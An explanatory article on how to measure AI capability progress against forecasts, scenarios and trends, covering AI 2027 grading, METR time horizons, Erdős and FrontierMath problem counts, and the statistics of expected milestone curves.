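# Tracking AI capability milestones against expected schedules

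## What it means for AI progress to be ahead of or behind schedule

Tracking AI progress against a schedule means comparing what AI systems have achieved by a given date with what a forecast, a past rate, a trend or a scenario implied they would have achieved by then. AI forecasters do this mainly to correct their own forecasts, moving the later dates back if progress has been slower than expected and forward if it has been faster. Choosing the schedule is harder than doing the arithmetic, and two assessments from 2026 seem to contradict each other because they used different schedules.

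The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that narrates AI development in stages through 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed the scenario depicts, with a working figure of about 75%. Two months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, himself and superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events), and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

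AI progress can be ahead of one schedule and behind another. One measure of progress is the length of software task that the best AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled human needs for it. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this to be about 3 hours at the end of 2026, but AI had already reached that level in April. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that a central trajectory at the scenario's speed would reach about three working weeks, or some 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Any result between 3 and 120 hours would be ahead of the forecasters' schedule and behind the scenario's.

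*AI 2027* was a modal forecast, as Todd describes it, meaning that it gave the single most likely path and not its authors' median. A forecaster's median can be much later than the mode. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach a slightly weaker milestone, Automated Coder, in mid-2027. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Mid-2027 is later than the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, but more than two years earlier than Lifland's median.

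### The chart and its two distances

A milestone is a stated capability or result that AI either has or has not reached by a given date. Examples are Automated Coder and solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematics problems that carry a million-dollar prize). The scorecard *AI 2027 Tracker* sorts 53 predictions from the scenario by status and lists 13 as "emerging" rather than as reached or not reached. That description may well be fair, but an emerging milestone cannot be counted until somebody rules that AI has reached it.

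A benchmark is a fixed test that produces a score for every AI system that takes it. A milestone can be the first time a system passes a stated score on a benchmark, such as 90%.

On a chart of milestone counts against dates, the cumulative curve shows how many milestones AI has reached by each date. The expected curve shows the number the schedule implies for each date. The scheduled date for any count is the date when the expected curve reaches that count.

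Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected curve is at 12 milestones at the end of 2026 and reaches 15 at the end of June 2027, but AI has already reached 15 by the end of 2026. AI is then three milestones ahead if we measure vertically, comparing milestone counts on the same date, and six months ahead if we measure horizontally, comparing the dates for reaching 15.

How much time a three-milestone lead represents depends on the slope of the expected curve at that point. If the curve were steeper and reached 15 by the end of January, the lead would be one month. On a nearly flat stretch, it could be several years.

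The same chart works with a score or a sum of money on the vertical axis, and the early grading of *AI 2027* has examples of both vertical and horizontal distances. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, a vertical lead of about $2 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had scheduled for June, which is a horizontal lag of about four months. Whether OpenAI was ahead of or behind the scenario therefore depended on which quantity was measured.

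Progress can also switch between being ahead of and behind schedule over time. In the summer of 2026, it trailed the scenario on most measures. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up AI development. By this measure, it estimated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, based on an outside estimate of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

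### Four kinds of schedule

Schedules come from four sources, and each source answers its own question.

Probability forecasts can be used to judge whether AI has done more than informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Because this spread is part of the schedule, a result of 30 hours would have been ahead of her median but no great surprise to her.

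Judging whether AI is moving faster than it used to requires a past rate for comparison, but no forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress can be faster than in the past and still be exactly on a forecaster's schedule, if the forecaster expected the acceleration. In this case, the forecasters had not expected it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures.

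An extrapolated trend extends a line or curve fitted to past data, and progress is on schedule if it keeps following that pattern. Cotra also used one of these. The length of software tasks that AI could handle had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 and stood at about five hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, a new model had already reached about 12. A past rate can give a very different schedule from the same history. Five-hour tasks took about seven years to come within reach, so a constant number of hours gained per year would have added less than one hour in 2026, while the doubling trend added almost 15. A result of 12 hours is therefore far ahead of the constant-rate schedule but short of the doubling trend's figure for the end of the year.

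A scenario can be used to check whether the world is following a particular story and at what speed. It ties together many things, such as revenue, computing power, security and politics, so reality can depart from it in direction as well as pace. For example, *AI 2027* has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues judged had not happened. A measure of pace cannot capture that kind of miss. A single storyline also has no probabilities attached, so slower progress than it describes does not by itself show that its authors were overconfident. They called themselves highly uncertain when they published it.

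### Scores, time horizons and dates

Three sorts of number turn up constantly in these comparisons.

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a test's questions or tasks that an AI gets right. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. Percentage points can be a misleading measure of speed, and Todd attributes part of his underestimate to this. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%.

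A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR sets the length by averaging the times of skilled people who completed the task successfully. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from test runs. The AI then makes six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so a schedule has to specify which one it uses.

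A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, and the AI typically finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

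Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

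Naam's main objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that METR measures its horizons on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and much real work is not like that. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that AI completed at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. His argument does not challenge METR's measurements of its own tasks, only their use as a schedule for everything else.

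A date forecast says when AI will reach a milestone. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster gives several: the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having happened, then the dates for 50% and 90%. The 50% date is the median, and the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the milestone comes before it or after it. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for Automated Coder in August 2026:

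| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The ranges are lopsided. Lifland's 10% date is two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date is more than forty years after it. An Automated Coder that arrived in January 2030 would be right on time by Lifland's forecast and more than two years late by Kokotajlo's, though Kokotajlo also considered a date that late possible.

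These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed it down, a missed date would not count against the forecasters. The forecasts also change. By November, all the forecasters in the group's next update expected an even stronger milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Any comparison with "the AI Futures Project's forecast" therefore has to specify which month's forecast it uses.

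"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. Todd compares that with a September 2026 result in which AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although formal validation could take several years. Because 2054 is the middle of many people's answers, some of them must have expected the result much sooner.

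### What the comparison takes for granted

Any schedule based on past milestones assumes stationarity, which means that the process producing them keeps the same rate, or the same trend, over the period compared. A household makes the same assumption if it burns 20 litres of heating oil a week in October and orders enough for the winter at that rate. It could run out by January because it burns more in colder weather, even though it measured October's use correctly.

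Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two separate straight lines fit those three measures best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other. A forecaster who drew a single line through the whole period would set expectations for 2026 too low, and AI would look ahead of schedule partly because of that error. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

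The other assumption is comparability, meaning that a score or count measures the same thing at each date compared. A runner who beats her personal best by two minutes can't conclude that she is fitter if the organizers moved the finish line between the two races.

The measures used to track AI progress change often, usually for good reasons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems ace a benchmark soon after its release, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores do not continue the old series. METR devised the time horizon partly to avoid this problem, by measuring both easy and hard tasks by how long they take a human. But METR's tasks change as well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and dropping 15, and that it also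 revised 53. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR made a new estimate of how long a human takes, so the same performance by the same AI could now produce a different time horizon.

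## Choosing the milestones and deciding when each has been reached

Two people can follow the same AI systems for a year and arrive at different milestone counts, because they started from different lists or ruled differently on the same items. The way to prevent this is to make as many of the decisions as possible before any results come in:

1. Freeze the list of milestones, wording included, before looking at results.
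2. Fix the number of items, which becomes the denominator of every later percentage.
3. Spread the items from easy to very hard.
4. Write a test for each item.
5. Name the judge, and the evidence the judge will accept.
6. Record the date AI reached a milestone separately from the date somebody announced it.

### Freezing the list

Cotra's predictions for 2026 come close to this procedure. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed ten tasks that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do, two in each of five fields: video games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each field by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In logistics, the two tasks were organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and a wedding for 100. Where a direct test was impractical, she would rely on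 the judgment of friends who understand current AI well. In unclear cases, the AI could spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task.

She graded the list in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she predicted. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which completed the easier of her mathematics tasks, and AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open research questions. As far as she knew, AI had not organized a wedding from start to finish. Someone listing the year's AI milestones from the news that August would have included many mathematics results and left out the wedding, because such a list contains only what AI has already done. Such a list also tends to overrepresent recent milestones, which people remember best, so a curve drawn from it rises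 steeply toward the present even if AI's actual pace is steady.

The wording of each milestone should also stay fixed. In January, Cotra's harder game task was to win at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game, about as often as a top player. In August, it was to win about as often as a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. This may only have been a clarification, since the January version also gave the AI time to learn the game. It didn't affect the result, because AI had met neither standard, but in a closer case it could have added a milestone to the number counted as reached.

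Adding items to a list later can distort the trend just as much. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that shows which are still open. *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the site's database month by month. Between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, the number of problems resolved by people or AI rose by 224. Existing entries changed to "resolved" 177 times, and another 54 problems were already resolved when they were added. Six reversals and one removal bring the total down to 224. Almost a quarter of the gross increase therefore came from extending the list.

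The list gained unsolved problems as well, and the number still unresolved went from 640 to 645. Progress would look rapid on a chart of solved problems but absent on a chart of remaining ones. Following only the 990 or so problems on the list at the start avoids both distortions.

### Denominators and difficulty

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced AI solutions as a numerator without a denominator, because companies publicize their successes but not their failures. In October 2026, OpenAI reported both numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), its agents solved at least 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company gave them, a success rate of roughly 9%. But OpenAI did not publish a list of the other 3,600 or so, so outsiders can't check whether those were harder or count how many are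 solved next year.

If all the items are about equally hard, AI may reach none of them for years and then nearly all of them at once, and the curve will show little about its pace before or after. Cotra later decided that her two video tasks, a coherent four-minute video and a ten-minute film of roughly festival quality, were too close together, because much of the difficulty of the longer film might lie in making any coherent four-minute scene. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Any tracker faces this problem, since the milestones that are easiest to judge may also be the ones AI reaches first.

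Items can also depend on each other. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 conjectures from the Erdős list, and an AI solves one by proving or disproving it. Bloom tried to choose problems so that solving one would not immediately settle another. But seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single insight could conceivably settle all seven, though that would surprise him. Three more are competing answers (5, 6 and 7) to the question of the minimum number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove 6 and 7, so one discovery would add three to the count.

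### Tests, judges and evidence

A computer program is a good way to check whether a milestone has been reached, if the milestone allows it. In January 2026, Epoch AI introduced *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a pilot list of 14 unsolved research problems that has since grown to 50. Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. For example, one problem is to find a polynomial with a particular set of symmetries. Nobody knew how to find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Epoch adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has also confirmed it. At the other extreme, "solved" on the website *Problem Hunting with LLMs* means only that a model has produced a purported solution.

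Verifiers can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution of the kind requested. On a list of 50, that probably leaves between 30 and 45 that a perfect AI could solve by satisfying the verifier. For the rest, it would have to prove that no solution exists, and Epoch would wait for mathematicians to accept the proof.

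The count of AI solutions to problems on this list has also depended on decisions no program could make. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced in March 2026 that AI had solved a problem about hypergraphs. In July, Epoch removed that problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported a second solution that summer.

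Two of Epoch AI's rulings in August depended on how much humans had contributed. It marked the polynomial problem as solved by humans, because one of the people who solved it with AI said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later, it provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI, although the credit went to three humans and Claude. That problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 mutually perpendicular rows.

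Until September, Epoch credited a solution to AI only if the AI worked autonomously, and otherwise credited humans. It then added a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It relabeled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any analysis with only two categories. The AI total can therefore rise without AI solving anything new, so anyone quoting it should give the date and say whether it includes "human + AI".

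Epoch publishes a dated log of these changes, so they can be reconstructed. In January, before there were any solutions, it also listed caveats it might later attach to solutions, including human collaboration, overlooked earlier results, brute-force computing and faulty verifiers. Most of the later disputes involved caveats on this list, but the list did not include notability, the reason for dropping the hypergraph problem.

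### Choices that change the count

Suppose a tracker counts a milestone as reached when AI has solved an open problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Of the agent's answers, 212 passed its own checker. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these and found 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, because of a flawed statement or a misread definition. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. The other five appeared to be new, but three of them solved only one part of a multi-part problem. The same week's work therefore gives a count of 63, 13, 5 or 2, depending on what the tracker accepts as a solution.

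Formal proof checkers confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but someone still has to decide whether that statement captures the intended problem.

Whether a model has reached a milestone can depend on how many attempts it gets and how much it may spend. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Epoch had metered its spending at another model's lower prices. At the correct prices that solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra reached five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

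The cap also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Writing the Lean version can be far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem from 1946 that an OpenAI model had disproved in May. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

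**Partial credit.** In May 2026, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of a problem. The nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when milestones would be feasible, which can be well before anyone bothers to do them. In Cotra's birthday party task, for example, AI seemed able to do every part, but she had not seen it do the whole task. She used two AI models to help with the grading. One model's assessment was that AI had probably organized such a party without anyone documenting it. The other model disagreed, and she called the result unclear. Her harder mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal could publish. AI had done mathematics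 of that standard, but several people told her it could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She judged the result ambiguous, though she thought AI had beaten the prediction in spirit.

**Public or internal systems.** OpenAI used unreleased models for both the unit distance conjecture and the 372 problems. A tracker that counts only open problems solved by public systems may never include these results, because by the time a public model can match them, the solutions will be in print and the model could look them up.

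The best of these rules depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what AI is capable of should probably count internal systems at any cost, while someone interested in its economic effects would do better to count affordable public systems. Either way, the tracker has to use the rule the schedule assumed. If forecasters predicted when a task would be feasible and the tracker waits until somebody has done it, AI progress will look slower than it is.

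### The date reached and the date announced

The Erdős list also shows how a tracker can get the dates wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. "Open" on the list means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

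On Christmas morning 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate posted an AI-generated solution to Erdős problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved one that humans had not. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware they had settled one of Erdős's questions.

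A tracker that uses the date of the status change could record a 1977 solution 48 years late. A past rate calculated from such dates would partly measure how fast people search old journals, which makes it a poor baseline for AI, because AI is good at searching them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems on the list. In the database, 28 problems changed to resolved that month and only three the next.

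For new AI results the delay is shorter, but it can still affect who counts as first. The DeepMind agent finished its run on 9 December 2025, and the paper appeared at the end of January. In those seven weeks, other people independently solved several of the same problems, so DeepMind was first by the date reached but not by the date announced. Internal logs can establish the date a result was reached, but only if the company kept them and is willing to share them.

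Rulings can change after publication too. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median prediction for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported a year-end result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the margin over the forecast. A tracker should show the old figure next to the new one so that readers don't mistake the correction for progress.

### Verdicts between yes and no

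The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. They never edit the wording after publication. So far they have graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong company. The report gives the accuracy both without credit for partials and with half credit. Full credit is the other extreme:

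| Predictions made in | Graded | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Half of the 2025 predictions were partials, so that year looks much worse than the earlier record if partials get no credit and slightly better if they get full credit. The forecasters grade their own predictions, so they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. The figure that gives partials no credit is safer for counting milestones, because AI that only came close to a threshold has not reached the milestone.

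In 2023 the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within twelve months. This had not happened by the deadline, but it has since. A record of forecasting accuracy should still count the prediction as a miss, while a cumulative curve should show the milestone at the date it happened. Anyone tracking milestones therefore has to keep checking them after their deadlines pass.

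The AI 2027 Tracker, an independent project, uses six statuses instead of three grades. One of its scorecards listed 14 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. Its maintainer reports the first three statuses as a combined total of 27 predictions, or 51%.

That total counts both predictions that have come true ("confirmed") and predictions judged likely to come true on time ("on track"). It would fall if an on-track prediction slipped, but a running total of milestones reached should never fall. Only the 14 confirmed predictions (26% of the list) and any of the three "ahead" predictions that have already come true clearly belong on a cumulative curve. A prediction can also count as "confirmed" even if it came true late. For example, the maintainer considers the scenario's prediction of 65% on OSWorld basically confirmed,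 just late.

To tell whether AI is keeping up with the scenario, we need to know how many predictions the scenario had scheduled by the same date, which we can't get from either 14 or 27. If it had scheduled 10, the 14 confirmed predictions would put AI four milestones ahead. If it had scheduled 20, AI would be six behind.

### When a milestone becomes undecidable

Sometimes the evidence a test relies on stops being produced. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Four questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models' capabilities are. One asked whether OpenAI would report a rating of High or above for persuasion by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was a 40% chance that it would.

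In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework. The company would instead address it through measures such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. OpenAI would no longer rate persuasion, so the survey's organizers eventually resolved the question as "not applicable". Because the question was about what OpenAI reported, an AI could have become extremely persuasive that year without affecting the answer.

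The same update nearly left them unable to resolve a second question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI now tracked biological and chemical capabilities together and had put nuclear and radiological ones in a separate research category. The organizers wrote in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that they would not be able to resolve the question, but they later resolved it as a yes. That may well have been the sensible reading, but they chose it after the categories had changed. It is safer to name in advance a second source, or a person who will decide, in case the original source disappears.

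A question that can't be resolved has to be removed from the expected total as well as from the results. The median forecasts for the four framework questions were 60%, 30%, 40% and 65%, which add up to 1.95 expected milestones. The persuasion question, forecast at 40%, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI had stopped testing persuasion. The other three resolved as yes. Without persuasion, forecasters expected 1.55 milestones and OpenAI's models reached three, a count gap of 1.45. Leaving the 40% in the expected total would shrink the gap to 1.05 by treating persuasion as a milestone the models had missed.

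## Drawing the expected curve from forecasts, past rates or trends

The 1.55 milestones that forecasters expected from OpenAI's framework were a sum of probabilities. Repeating that addition for every date gives an expected curve. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that AI reaches milestone i by date t, then for a list of n milestones

expected count at t = F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)

A milestone adds either 1 or 0 to the count, so one with a 70% chance adds 0.7 on average. The sum is correct even if the milestones influence each other. Here is an invented list of five:

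| Milestone | Chance by end of 2026 | Chance by end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected count | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The expected number of milestones reached by a given date is the sum of their probabilities, which can differ from the number whose median date has passed. Counting median dates rounds every probability of at least 50% up to 1 and every lower one down to 0. At the end of 2026 this gives three milestones (A, B and C, with C's median date falling on that day) instead of 2.5. Rounding A and B up adds 0.4 and rounding D and E down removes 0.4, but rounding C up adds another 0.5. At the end of 2027 the count is four instead of 3.2. The count can also be too low. If a forecaster gives ten milestones a 30% chance each, she expects three to be reached, but counting median dates gives zero.

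The error could be large on a real list. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 33 of 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Counting median dates would therefore schedule 33 tasks by late 2033. The sum of the probabilities for all 39 tasks could be anywhere from 16.5 to 36, depending on how far each probability was from 50%.

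### How far the count can stray from the curve

The actual number of milestones reached must be a whole number, so it will differ from the expected 2.5, and a tracker also needs to know how large a difference would be normal. If the milestones are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ). At the end of 2026, the variance is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.85, so the standard deviation is 0.92. The chance of reaching two or three milestones is then 74%, and the chance of reaching four or more is 13%.

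But AI milestones tend to arrive together, because the same inputs drive progress on all of them. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs: researcher effort, funding, work on training data, better algorithms and the fall in computing costs. Answers varied widely, but on average respondents thought each input had contributed substantially. In the forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues use, a single index of AI capability drives both company revenue and the speed-up of coding, so a jump in the index brings both closer to their thresholds. Forecasting errors are shared too, because someone who has misjudged the general pace of AI will probably be wrong about all five milestones in the same direction.

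The variance therefore needs a covariance term for each pair of milestones:

variance = Σᵢ σᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ, where σᵢ² = Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between milestones i and j. The five standard deviations are 0.3, 0.458, 0.5, 0.458 and 0.3, and the products of the ten pairs of standard deviations add up to 1.608. If every pair of milestones has a correlation of 0.3, the extra term is 2 × 0.3 × 1.608 = 0.965. The variance rises to 1.815 and the standard deviation to about 1.35. Four milestones by the end of 2026 would be 1.6 standard deviations above the curve if the milestones were independent, but only 1.1 with this correlation.

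A correlation of 0.3 is too high for three of the pairs. For example, A is so much more likely than E that their correlation would be only 0.11 even if AI never reached E without also reaching A. Setting those three pairs to their maximum correlations lowers the standard deviation slightly, to 1.32. The standard deviation would be 1.5, the highest these probabilities allow, if AI always reached the milestones in order from A to E.

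Correlation matters even more on long lists. Suppose a list has 50 milestones, each with a 50% chance of being met, so the expected count is 25. The standard deviation is 3.5 if the milestones are independent and 14 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. A count of 35 would look like strong evidence of fast progress in the first case but would be unremarkable in the second. Adding more milestones doesn't help much if they all depend on the same few advances.

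Nobody knows the true correlations, but a tracker can avoid guessing them by running a simulation. Each run draws a general speed of progress at random, moves all the milestone dates earlier or later to match, and counts how many milestones AI has reached by the date in question. After a few thousand runs, the spread of the counts includes the effect of the shared speed. The spread still depends on how much the tracker lets the speed vary, which most people will find easier to judge than a correlation.

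### From three dates to a full curve

Forecasters rarely give a probability for every date. AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It then fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. Statisticians often use this distribution for waiting times, because it starts at zero and has a long right tail. Two numbers define it, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that the wait is over within t years is

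F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, integrated from 0 to t/θ

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 1 as t grows. A computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times, close to the survey answers. The curve also gives probabilities for other times, such as 24% within ten years.

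A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always fit all three points a respondent gives. The gamma curve that matches the 10% and 50% dates in Lifland's August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder puts the 90% date around 2035, about 35 years earlier than he did.

Adamczewski found that the squared-error method fits more than 15% of responses extremely poorly. For example, one respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Squared error penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although a miss at 99% is a far bigger change of opinion. He recommends minimizing the log loss instead, which for stated probabilities p and fitted probabilities q is −Σ[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]. He thinks a flexible curve that passes through all three points is better still. Neither change made much difference to the average of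 all the survey's curves, so the gamma distribution is probably good enough for a large survey, but with only three forecasters, one bad fit could distort the whole schedule.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) points out that a gamma curve also assumes that AI eventually reaches every milestone. Grace and colleagues coded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone never happens, a simple fix is to fit the curve to the other 80% and multiply it by 0.8.

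Milestones that AI has already reached cause the opposite problem. The AI Impacts survey kept every task from its 2016 list, even if its authors thought AI could already do it, but a gamma curve starts at a probability of zero on the day of the survey. A tracker should give such tasks a probability of 1 from the start or leave them off both curves.

### Averaging the forecasters

Grace and colleagues combine the individual curves by taking the mean probability at each date. In a similar 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead drew one gamma curve from the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. The result was steeper but reached 50% in nearly the same year. Adamczewski prefers the median probability at each date but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. In his comparisons, the median started below the mean and later rose above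 it.

The mean has a practical advantage for milestone counts. If every forecaster answers every question, averaging the curves and then adding them up gives the same expected count as adding up each forecaster's probabilities and then averaging the totals. With medians, the two methods generally give different counts, so a tracker would have to choose between them.

One objection to the mean is that it hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, averaging 1% with 10% gives 5.5%, and averaging 0.1% with 10% gives 5.05%, although 1% is ten times 0.1%. This matters a great deal when forecasting a single catastrophe, but in an expected count the difference is less than a hundredth of a milestone.

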